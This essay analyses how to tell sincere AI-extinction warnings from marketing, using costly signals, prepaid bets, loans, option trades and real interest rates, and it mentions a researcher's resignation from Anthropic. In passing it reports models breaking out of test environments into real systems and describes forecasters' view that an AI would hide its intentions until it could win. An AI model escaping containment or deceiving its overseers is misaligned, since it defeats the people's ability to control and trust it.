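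Ehrlich's career shows that a forecaster with a separate source of respect can survive a very public mistake. The Crafoord Prize recognised his research on animal and plant populations, which was good regardless of his famine forecasts, so his career doesn't show that universities reward false alarms. A computer scientist who is wrong about extinction, in either direction, would probably keep their standing as a computer scientist. A full-time campaigner or professional sceptic has less to fall back on, and so has more reason never to admit a mistake.

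### The argument over Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gives his time at Anthropic as three years, but The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) reports that he had been there for four months, after three years at OpenAI.

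Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before their first shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left two months before that point. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned shares in OpenAI, whose value could rise if his warning made AI seem powerful, or fall if it led governments to restrict the technology.

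Others still employed by Anthropic supported Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, whose forecast of more than 10% comes from the same exchange, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. It seems unlikely that he said this to promote the company. The physicist Stephen Hawking also wrote about the fear in 2014, before AI companies had these products to sell, and academics with no AI company to promote signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023.

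Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, thinks readers should distrust such warnings. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), he argues that stories about rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat comes from the companies themselves. Some circumstantial evidence supports him. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may assume that an AI powerful enough to end the world could also do anybody's job. Within days, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, possibly under rules that The Ringer suggests could benefit Anthropic.

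In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) writes that whatever tech executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harm AI is already doing. She points out that the warnings arrived just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and the use of AI in schools. She also thinks the people who profit from the AI boom will probably profit from spending on AI safety too.

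Much of this can be true at the same time, because an employee can be sincerely afraid while his employer finds his fear useful. Evidence that Coxon meant what he said therefore doesn't answer Marx, whose main target is the companies, and Coxon could be right even if the companies benefit.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A *costly signal* is an action that is a smaller sacrifice for someone who means what they say than for someone who doesn't. Suppose the shares Coxon gave up would have been worth $1 million in 2031. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by then, he has given up an expected $500,000. A colleague who sees no such risk would be giving up the full $1 million, and so has less reason to do the same.

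If an employee who fears extinction is ten times as likely to give up the shares as one who doesn't, a reader who had thought Coxon equally likely to be sincere or pretending would now put the odds that he is sincere at 10 to 1, or about 91%. Fame could reduce that ratio, because his posts had more than 115 million views by the next day and a speaker with that audience can earn money in other ways.

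The effect on the reader's estimate of extinction risk should be much smaller. Coxon gave up money because of what he believed, but people often make sacrifices for false beliefs. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though Axios's headline calls him a whistleblower. He feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

If AI companies' executives use fear to sell AI, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers instead tone down their language for the press, but he is only one witness. Private messages disclosed in a lawsuit would be better evidence, provided the senders hadn't expected anyone outside the company to read them.

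The timing of the warnings is weak evidence for either view so far. Coxon's posts came before two large share offerings, as Marx would expect, but also soon after both companies had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Marx's view will gain support if executives stop issuing warnings once they have sold the shares, and Coxon's will if they keep issuing them when there is nothing to sell and issue more after serious incidents.

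The market reaction somewhat weakens Marx's argument. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the days of warnings, so if the warnings were marketing, they didn't raise share prices that week. But share prices fall for many reasons, and a company planning to sell shares months later might accept a brief fall if the warnings made it seem all-powerful.

Accepting a real loss would be harder to explain as self-interest. Fortune reports that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict, but making that promise involved no loss. Anthropic would lose a lot by delaying a profitable model while a rival released its own, or by supporting a rule that hurt it more than OpenAI. Supporting a rule that hurt only its smaller competitors would be consistent with both sincerity and self-interest.

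Companies and investors who call the risk negligible can take a similar test. Suppose a company says that the chance of its AI causing $1 trillion of damage is one in ten million a year. The expected cost is then

$1,000,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = $100,000 a year

which is trivial for a large AI company. If its managers believe their own number, they should be willing to accept full legal liability for such a disaster and to buy insurance against it. The insurance matters because a bankrupt company can't pay $1 trillion. If they lobby against liability instead, they may think the risk is higher than they say, or they may be worried about frivolous lawsuits. An insurer's quote would help to separate the two. A public bet is another costly signal, and one that individuals on either side can afford.

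Lennard's claim needs its own test, because sincere warnings can still be a distraction. One could count hearings, bills and news reports about data centres and AI in schools before and after a wave of extinction warnings. If she is right, the number should fall, or at least grow more slowly than it would have otherwise. There is a small piece of evidence against her from September 2026. The Ringer quotes Donald Trump complaining of a "SICK conspiracy against AI and Data Centers", so he was still paying attention to data centres despite the warnings.

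The critics' incomes are also worth checking. The news site Zeteo published Marx's essay for paying subscribers, alongside one by the AI researcher Nate Soares arguing that the threat is real. Both writers helped to sell subscriptions, even though they disagree about whether AI will kill everyone.

### Pressure from colleagues

Besides money, forecasters have reputations to protect, and most would rather not seem foolish or disloyal to their friends. In the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often work on AI risk, people describe social pressure both to understate and to exaggerate their worry about AI. Yudkowsky suspects that many members who expect superintelligence to kill everyone say something milder because it sounds better in polite company. Some doubters say that members who privately consider the idea nonsense diplomatically call the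 risk uncertain but worrying.

Both accounts can be accurate. Someone who fears AI may understate that fear to politicians, and someone who doubts the danger may understate that doubt to friends who work on AI safety. Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts something like this, since each speaker shades towards what the audience already believes. Someone who publicly estimates 10% could therefore privately believe 60% or 0.1%, and two people with those private beliefs would appear to agree mostly because each was being polite to their audience.

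The pressure isn't the same for everyone. One doubter within the movement says nobody has maligned or censored him, but other members have largely ignored his arguments. Another member, who worked at a large funder of AI safety research, denies that politeness explains why he sounds less certain than Yudkowsky. He says they disagree about how confident anyone can be about technologies that don't exist yet. People at either end of a range of opinion also tend to feel that others are pushing them towards the middle, even when the others simply disagree.

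An organiser could measure the pressure to fit in by randomly assigning half of a group to give their probabilities of extinction anonymously and the other half to give theirs under their own names. If the anonymous answers averaged 5% and the signed ones 15%, that would suggest that members were exaggerating their fear to fit in. The opposite result would suggest that they were hiding it. The test would be worth running at an AI company, a safety charity and a university department known for its doubters, because the pressure probably favours different answers in each.

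## How to write a bet that pays out before the end

An anonymous survey might show what people say when they can't be identified, but they risk no money by answering. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit" because people who exaggerate lose money. The forum post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes him and a correction from the economist Noah Smith, who points out that people also bet to offset other risks. A farmer might bet on a drought, for example, just to have some money if his crops fail.

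Extinction makes winnings from a bet harder to collect. Prepaid bets partly solve this by having the doubter pay first, and several people have signed one.

### Three signed bets

| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn | Caplan and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter pays | $100, January 2017 | €10,000, spring 2024 | $250, April 2026 |
| Concerned side repays, plus inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
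| Due | 1 January 2030 | January 2028 | 1 January 2030 |
| No repayment if | AI has left no humans alive on Earth | Colbourn and all his heirs are dead | Same as in 2017 |
| Real interest rate | 5.5% a year | 21% a year | 21% a year |
| Break-even risk, if money earns 5% | 6% | 40% | 40% |

Yudkowsky drafted the terms of the 2017 bet, which Caplan published in full. If any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on the due date, Caplan wins, even if AI systems have taken over. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world, though he would have trouble collecting the money. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes the money, as long as the heir inherited more than $200.

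Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against a computer beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. After that, he wanted Caplan's winning record on the side of human survival. He warned that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong opinion.

Grilo sent his €10,000 to PauseAI instead of to Colbourn. Colbourn has to pay Grilo, or a charity of Grilo's choice, in January 2028. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo explains that 78% of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. He had since come to think animal welfare was a better cause, and he expected the bet to leave him with more money to give to it. Colbourn wanted to get the money to PauseAI early and to show people how serious he was.

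The third bet, which Caplan (2026) announced in *Bet On It* on 21 April, uses the 2017 terms with a much shorter wait. Caplan considers it a much better deal for himself than the first, since he will double his money in under four years. He adds that people who fear AI should think he is even more likely to lose than in 2017, because AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected.

### What each side has to believe

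Caplan's figure of 5.5% a year for the 2017 bet is 2^(1/13) − 1, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. The same calculation gives 21% a year for the 2024 bet, which Grilo counts as lasting 3.67 years. These are real rates because the repayments rise with inflation.

Suppose Dora pays Carl an amount X now, and Carl will repay 2X after T years if humanity still exists. Carl could otherwise earn a real return of r a year, so a repayment of 2X costs him 2X / (1 + r)ᵀ in today's money. If p is his probability of extinction before the due date, he has to make that repayment with probability 1 − p. He gains on average if

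X > (1 − p) × 2X / (1 + r)ᵀ

which is the same as

p > 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ / 2

With a 5% return, (1 + r)ᵀ is 1.89 for the 2017 bet. Half of that is 0.94, so Yudkowsky breaks even if he thinks there is about a 6% chance of doom by 2030. For the 2024 bet, (1 + r)ᵀ is 1.20. Half of that is 0.60, so Colbourn breaks even at about 40%.

The formula assumes that Carl spends the money immediately, on something that does him good before any disaster. It also assumes that he will repay if he is alive, that money will be as useful to him then as it is now, and that he doesn't care about publicity or taking a gamble. None of these assumptions is quite true of the people who signed.

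Dora's calculation is the same in reverse. Grilo invests in a fund of world shares, which returned about 5% a year in real terms between 1900 and 2022, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment on average (1.20 / 2). He expected to receive about 90%. Nearly all of his doubt was about whether Colbourn would repay him, since he put the chance of extinction at one in ten million a year.

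The break-even risk depends heavily on the return that Carl could earn elsewhere:

| Real return | 2017 bet | 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Any risk will do | 29% |
| 15% | Any risk will do | 16% |
| 21% | Any risk will do | About 0% |

Doubling the money is only a convention, and it excludes many sincere people. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts extinction at 10% over ten years, roughly the lower end of Hubinger's forecast, and a doubter puts it at one in a million. At 5% annual interest, €10,000 grows to €16,289 in ten years. The doubter should want that much back, plus about two cents for the risk of extinction. The concerned forecaster should be willing to promise up to €16,289 / 0.9 = €18,099. A repayment of €17,200 would suit them both. If the doubter insisted on €20,000, the concerned forecaster should refuse, and his refusal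 would not show that he was exaggerating his fear.

Bettors can change the event that triggers payment as well as the price. One commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. This tests whether such an AI would kill everyone, without requiring the bettors to agree on when it will arrive. The bet doesn't suit a doubter who thinks that nobody will ever build one, because he would expect never to be paid.

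### Why not take out a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage either if the world ends.

This objection is stronger than it first appears. Suppose Carl can borrow X from a bank at a real interest rate of i. His expected repayment is (1 − p) × X(1 + i)ᵀ for the loan and (1 − p) × 2X for the bet. Both include the chance of survival, 1 − p, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. Carl should choose the smaller repayment whether he puts the probability of doom at 1% or 99%.

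His probability of doom still affects whether he should borrow at all. Colbourn said he could borrow at about 10% through Aave, a lending service that takes cryptocurrency as security. At that rate he would owe about €14,200 on a €10,000 loan after 3.67 years, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. Even if the 10% were a real rate, the loan would break even at a doom probability of 16%. Someone who put that probability at 25% should therefore take the loan and refuse the bet. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, made a similar argument and concluded that Colbourn had made a bad bet given his own beliefs.

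Several commenters, citing Yudkowsky, also objected that if Colbourn sets money aside to repay the bet, he gets no benefit from that money before the end. At 5% interest, he would need to put away about €16,700 in 2024 to have €20,000 when the bet falls due. He could instead have given €10,000 of that to PauseAI himself, kept the other €6,700, and owed nothing. The bet only helps him if he can repay with money he couldn't have spent earlier, such as future wages.

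The first of Colbourn's three replies was that he could not get an ordinary bank loan, because banks want a stable income and his was irregular. The rate on the cryptocurrency loan available to him could also rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral if something went wrong with the lender. His irregular income is a good reason for not borrowing from a bank, but it explains less about why he didn't take the cryptocurrency loan. He conceded only that this loan's rate might not be much better.

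He also thought that a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. That belief would justify agreeing to repay double even if he considered extinction unlikely, just as a charity might borrow at a high rate to save people from a flood. The bet is therefore a poor guide to his probability of doom.

His main reason was publicity, and he saw the extra interest partly as an advertising cost. A loan is private, whereas the bet started a long public argument about whether AI would kill everyone. He hoped it would persuade at least one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

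Caplan turns the loan argument against the people who use it. He says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This has some force against someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90%. Such a person could justify borrowing at a real interest rate of more than 90% a year over the length of the 2026 bet, assuming a 5% return is available elsewhere. But someone who puts the chance at 10% could justify only about 8% a year, and many unsecured loans cost more than that.

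People have reasons to save even when they expect the worst. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* pointed out that someone who sees a 95% chance of the universe disappearing should still plan for the other 5%, when he will need his pension. The post notes that people with a fatal diagnosis change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical bills. If so, the fact that someone hasn't remortgaged his house is weak evidence that he is insincere about expecting doom.

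### Making sure the loser pays

The doubter in a prepaid bet is a lender and has to worry about being repaid. A commenter on the 2017 bet thought that whether both men would remember to settle it mattered more than whether the world would end. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor might depend on how strongly he believed in the danger.

Colbourn's bet raised the same problem. If he still expected everyone to die soon when the debt fell due, he might think it right to spend the money on preventing that. A commenter said this made him wary of such bets, because he didn't see how anyone could accept one in good faith. Colbourn answered that the willingness to use up shared resources for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo accepted the risk because he expected the world to look much the same in 2028, and so didn't expect Colbourn to be much more worried by then.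 That assumption looks weaker after the warnings of late 2026.

Stein-Perlman also argued that if Colbourn couldn't find €10,000 of his own to donate, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have €20,000 later. A debtor rich enough to be safe has little need of the bet, so anyone who does need it might not be able to repay.

Collateral reduces the risk of default, but it usually makes the bet less useful to the person who provides it. In the simplest arrangement *Long Term Bets* describes, two people who trust each other confirm the terms by email. If they trust each other less, they can both pay into a joint investment account. If they trust each other very little, they can use Long Bets, a service run by the Long Now Foundation. *Long bets by confidence level* explains that each side puts in the same amount, at least $200, and the winner's chosen charity gets both stakes and half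 of the investment income. If two people each put in $1,000 for ten years and the investments return 7% a year, the charity gets about $2,967.

This works well for the post's example, a bet about talking horses. For a bet about extinction, it would bring back the problem that prepayment was meant to solve, because Carl would hand over his $1,000 at the start and, if he were right, no charity would be left to receive the winnings.

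A house would make better collateral, since the owner can still live in it or rent it out while it secures the debt. Colbourn offered to use one, but he had heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract. He also considered *escrow*, in which a third party holds the money, but both sides would have to trust that party, and the money couldn't be used in the meantime. Automatic contracts in cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices fell. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the stakes, though he accepted that strangers might not believe him.

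*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a deal written as conditional gifts instead of a bet. The pseudonymous donor bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn separately promised him gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. Each gift depends on more than a billion people being alive at the time. This form may be easier to enforce than a wager, though bruce says there is no guarantee.

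The instalments are useful because a lender who gets nothing in July 2026 finds out 18 months early that he has a problem. If he is paid, he has already recovered most of his money. Getting much of the money back sooner also improves his return, so the real interest rate is again about 21% a year, even though bruce considered his odds less favourable than Grilo's because he gets back one and a half times his money instead of double.

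Colbourn's three lenders also share a risk, because all of them might have trouble collecting if his investments fell sharply. He owes two of them money in January 2028, and he has offered to bet up to $250,000 in total. Anyone who pays up front on a bet should ask how many other bets of this kind the other party has signed.

### Bad timing and good publicity

A concerned forecaster can be right about the danger of AI and still lose a bet on it. *You can't really bet on doom* describes a hypothetical forecaster who predicts a collapse between 2028 and 2030. Those years instead bring record economic growth, so the forecaster loses the bet and pays. A rogue AI then destroys everything in 2032.

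Colbourn knew he was taking this risk. He would have preferred a five-year bet but accepted an earlier date to get the first one signed. According to Grilo, Colbourn thought the chance of extinction before the repayment date was slightly under 50%. At exactly 50%, he would receive €10,000 and expect to repay €10,000, which Grilo counted as breaking even. If money earns 5% a year, the expected repayment is worth about €8,400 in 2024, so Colbourn would be about €1,600 ahead. He also said in the same discussion that he was "maybe 60%" sure of doom, but a bet needs a date and he gave none for that estimate.

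Some critics disliked the publicity. One commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a bet that loses money on average as an honest judgment of the odds, in the hope that attention for a cause will make up for the loss. He compared Colbourn's bet with one by the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who had wagered that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days and later conceded. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, partly because he saw about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay and partly because he expected his investments to more than double.

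Colbourn had hoped to bet against someone who wanted AI to develop faster and thought the danger was nonsense, but Grilo had spent years donating to AI safety. Several others who were worried about AI also offered to bet against Colbourn, one for a sum of up to six figures. Their offers suggest that he was paying more than he needed to, and show how few people worried about AI expected everybody to be dead by the end of 2027.

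### Betting on protective policies

Some people who fear AI have proposed betting on laws and treaties that would make survival more likely. For example, Carl could bet that the US will impose a moratorium on new data centres. If it does, he wins money and probably has longer to spend it. If it doesn't, he loses money, but he might not have had long to use it anyway.

Suppose Carl and Dora both think that the moratorium has a 20% chance of passing. Carl thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Dora expects humanity to survive either way. A ticket pays €1 if the moratorium passes, and neither of them will spend any money until the danger is over. A euro that Carl keeps will be useful to him only if he survives, which has a probability of

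0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The ticket will be useful to him only if the moratorium passes and he survives, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. He should therefore pay at most 0.18 / 0.58, or 31 cents. The ticket is worth 20 cents to Dora, so she could sell him one for 25 cents and both would expect to gain. An exchange could hold the stakes, so neither would need to trust the other.

Carl's 31 cents is his probability that the moratorium passes, given that humanity survives. Someone who considered AI harmless but gave the moratorium a 31% chance would pay the same. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know Carl's plain forecast of 20%. Dividing the odds of 31 to 69 by the odds of 20 to 80 gives 1.8, so Carl thinks survival is 1.8 times as likely with the moratorium as without it. But the ratio would also be 1.8 if he put survival at 9% with the moratorium and 5% without.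 The two numbers together can show that he thinks the moratorium affects survival, but not how likely he thinks extinction is.

Carl may not even know which side to take. If a good policy led to safe superintelligence, most things might become so cheap that extra money hardly mattered. If he wanted the money to reduce the risk, it would be most useful while the outcome was still undecided, and almost useless if the world was already safe or beyond help. He would have to guess which of these situations a moratorium would bring about.

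People can also influence policies. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, studies how bettors behave when they can change the likelihood of the event they bet on. A €100 bet on a moratorium gives Carl another reason to campaign for it, and gives whoever bets against him a €100 incentive to obstruct it. While the bet is open, Carl can't spend the €100 on his campaign. Policy bets might still be a sensible way for a concerned forecaster to make money, particularly if other traders ignore the connection with survival. But they are a worse test of belief about extinction than a prepaid bet, because they add a disagreement about politics.

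### What a signature reveals

By signing, Grilo showed that he thought the chance of not getting paid was below about 40%, but not that he believed his figure of one in ten million. Someone who put extinction at 20% and fully trusted Colbourn to pay should also have signed.

Better odds would not help much with a probability that small. On Grilo's assumptions, €10,000 should grow to about €11,961 by the time Colbourn repays. A one in ten million chance of extinction would justify asking for about a tenth of a cent more, and a 1% chance that Colbourn forgets, goes bankrupt or refuses to pay would justify €120 more. No lender could set the repayment precisely enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in a thousand. Prepaid bets can therefore test whether a doubter would stake money against a risk of 10% or 40%, but not the tiny probabilities that doubters often state.

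The concerned side's signature is even harder to interpret, because many different beliefs would justify it. Colbourn may have feared AI, expected his investments to return 21% a year, valued the publicity, or all three. Someone who never meant to repay would also sign.

Philosophers and economists have studied a more general version of this problem. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the chances are even, but he would stake everything on her survival because nothing, including money, would matter to him if she died. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he was certain she would survive. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* examines how an expert's other stakes in an event can distort the probabilities that people infer from lotteries, scoring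 rules and promissory notes, and a prepaid bet is more or less a promissory note.

Paying Carl first gives him money he can use whether or not the world ends, which Mr Smith never had. But the value of the repayment depends on what the surviving world is like. If Carl expects AI to make everyone so rich that a euro in 2028 will be worth half as much to him, repaying €20,000 will feel like repaying €10,000. At a 5% return he should then sign even if he thinks the risk of extinction is zero, and an observer would mistake his optimism about AI for pessimism.

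Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, offers a way around such problems. His example is a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. She would value money more if he did, so her bets on his recovery would be misleading. He is in a trial that gives him an equal chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he got, so her bets on which one he got should reflect her beliefs.

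Suppose those bets show that she would think it 75% likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and one third likely if he didn't. The overall chance that he had the drug is 50%, so her probability x that he recovers must satisfy

0.75x + (1/3)(1 − x) = 0.5

which gives x = 40%. She has revealed how likely she thinks his recovery is without ever betting on it. One more step gives her belief about his chances without the drug. She thinks that he would have had the placebo in a quarter of the cases where he recovered, so his chance of recovering on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 20%.

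The method needs a bet that can be settled in either outcome. She has to be able to collect on the drug question whether or not her husband recovers. Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, so half of the necessary information would be missing. But the method could work for a survivable catastrophe if somebody found a suitable second question and courts could still enforce the bets.

*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another of Caplan's bets, one that doesn't involve extinction. It is a $5,000 wager on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that it will, but hasn't decided whether the change will be wonderful or terrible. Anyone alive then will be able to see who won, though Caplan is the judge, which requires some trust. A win for Karnofsky would show that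 Caplan had underestimated AI, but not that AI was going to kill anyone, because either a collapse or a boom that made everybody rich could win him the bet.

A signed bet on extinction is more informative if both people also publish the return they expect on their other money, the chance of default, and the cheapest loan the concerned side could have had instead. The size of the stake matters too. A commenter on the 2017 bet remarked that $100 over 13 years was a trivial sum for either man and didn't look like a costly way to show sincerity. By his own account, Yudkowsky more or less signed for the joke. Colbourn's €20,000 is harder to dismiss as a joke, though it would be better evidence of his fear of AI if he had not also expected his investments to double.

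## What market prices can and cannot show

Colbourn had to find someone willing to bet against him. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear AI could trade on the financial markets instead. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he complains that many of them say there is no way to bet against shares before an apocalypse, although he thinks there are several.

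### The trades

To *short* a share, a trader borrows it, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. Suppose Carl shorts a share at $100. He makes $40 if it falls to $60 but loses $100 if it rises to $200, and his possible loss has no limit. He also has to put up more collateral as the price rises. The blog Strange Loop Canon points out that he could be right that the price will crash and still run out of money before it does.

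A *put option* is safer, because Carl can lose only what he pays for it. Suppose a fund that tracks the share market stands at $100, and he pays $1 for the right to sell it at $70 at any time in the next year. If the fund falls to $40, the option pays him $30. If it stays above $70, he loses the $1. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts like this and keeping the rest of one's savings in shares. At these invented prices, $5,000 of puts would pay $150,000 in the crash, so Carl would expect to break even if he thought such a crash happened about once in thirty years.

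Carl could also buy *volatility*, or bet that prices will move a lot in either direction, for example by buying both a put and a *call option*, the right to buy at a fixed price. If both have a fixed price of $100 and the pair costs $15, he gains if the fund ends the year below $85 or above $115. Finally, he could short long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

| Trade | AI boom | Crisis that unfolds over months | Sudden extinction |
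|---|---|---|---|
| Short shares | Large loss | Gain | Nobody left to collect |
| Buy puts | Small loss | Large gain | Nobody left to collect |
| Buy volatility | Gain if prices jump | Gain | Nobody left to collect |
| Short long-term bonds | Gain if rates rise | Loss if people rush to buy safe bonds | Nobody left to collect |

### What a refusal to trade reveals

Cowen's 2026 post responds to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks shorting shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026) similarly reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy investments, such as shares in the chip maker Nvidia. He says the opposite of their view, in investment terms, is that AI is a bubble.

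Cowen doesn't think owning AI shares says much about a person's beliefs, since shares usually earn a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong. He thinks buying the puts would show what people really believe. But suppose Carl sees a 10% chance of sudden extinction this year and only a 2% chance of a crash that leaves him time to collect. He should refuse the $1 put, because 2% is less than the one-in-thirty chance needed to break even. Dora thinks extinction is absurd but sees a 10% chance that the AI bubble bursts, so she should buy it. Someone who used puts to measure fear of extinction would wrongly conclude that Dora fears it more than Carl does.

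Cowen would reply that Carl's 2% is too low. He thinks many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of visible trouble in which the puts would pay. At a conference in Berkeley, people who feared AI told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because the AI would deceive everyone. He answered that they were predicting their own arguments would never persuade another investor.

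This is a good argument against someone who expects a series of worsening accidents. American share prices reached a record high in February 2020 while a new virus was spreading, then fell by about a third in five weeks. Some people who had worried early and bought puts made a lot of money. The argument is weaker against someone who expects an AI to hide its intentions until it can win. Strange Loop Canon's author first thought such people were wrong to say they couldn't bet, then changed his mind, though he also calls their belief unfalsifiable. Persuading investors might not lower share prices either, because an investor who came to agree with Chivers would probably buy AI shares.

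### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) also find share prices hard to interpret. An AI boom could raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. The company that benefits most may also not be publicly traded. They suggest looking instead at *real interest rates*, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to die or become much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

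The standard equation for this says that, at the going interest rate, a saver gets as much out of the last euro saved as out of the last euro spent. With a term for extinction, it is

1 = β × (1 − q) × E[u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)] × (1 + r)

Here r is the real interest rate and q is the chance of extinction within the year. β measures patience, and is slightly below 1 for someone who would rather have things now. C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, u′ is the extra satisfaction from consuming a little more, and E means the average over possible futures. If each 1% rise in consumption is equally satisfying, and consumption grows at a steady rate g, this becomes

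1 + r = (1 + g) / (β × (1 − q))

In Chow and colleagues' example without extinction, 1% impatience (β = 1/1.01) and 1% growth give a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI, would raise the rate to 31%. If everyone instead believed in a 10% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would rise to about 13% (1.02 / 0.9 = 1.133). As a rule of thumb, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

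Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But the people in these studies expected the world to carry on after they died, and they might have left their savings to somebody.

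Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates on inflation-protected bonds from several countries with economists' ten-year growth forecasts. An extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. Expected growth explained about a quarter of the variation in rates at best, and much less in most of their tests, so other things matter too, such as uncertainty, which lowers rates by making people save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might not raise rates if it brought new products that people were eager to buy, but say that fear of extinction still would.

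### Real yields in late 2026

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, where they concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. Rates have risen since. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The thirty-year real yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) and was about 2.95% on 24 September 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

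The equation shows how much higher the ten-year yield should be if every investor shared a given belief:

| Chance of extinction | Added to the ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| One in ten million a year (Grilo) | 0.00001 points |
| One in a thousand a year | 0.1 points |
| 10% over ten years (the lower end of Hubinger's forecast) | 1.1 points |
| 10% a year | 11 points |

Investors as a group clearly don't believe in a 10% yearly chance of extinction. The yield is much less informative about Hubinger's forecast. It has risen by 1.3 points since 2022, slightly more than his forecast would add, but there are plenty of other explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist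 at JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters investors may expect an AI productivity boom. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the rise to government deficits, because yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November.

The timing of a change in yields can also mislead people. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% on 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributed rising yields that week to worries that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, but a concerned forecaster might be tempted to link the rise to the lectures Christiano gave in Toronto the same week.

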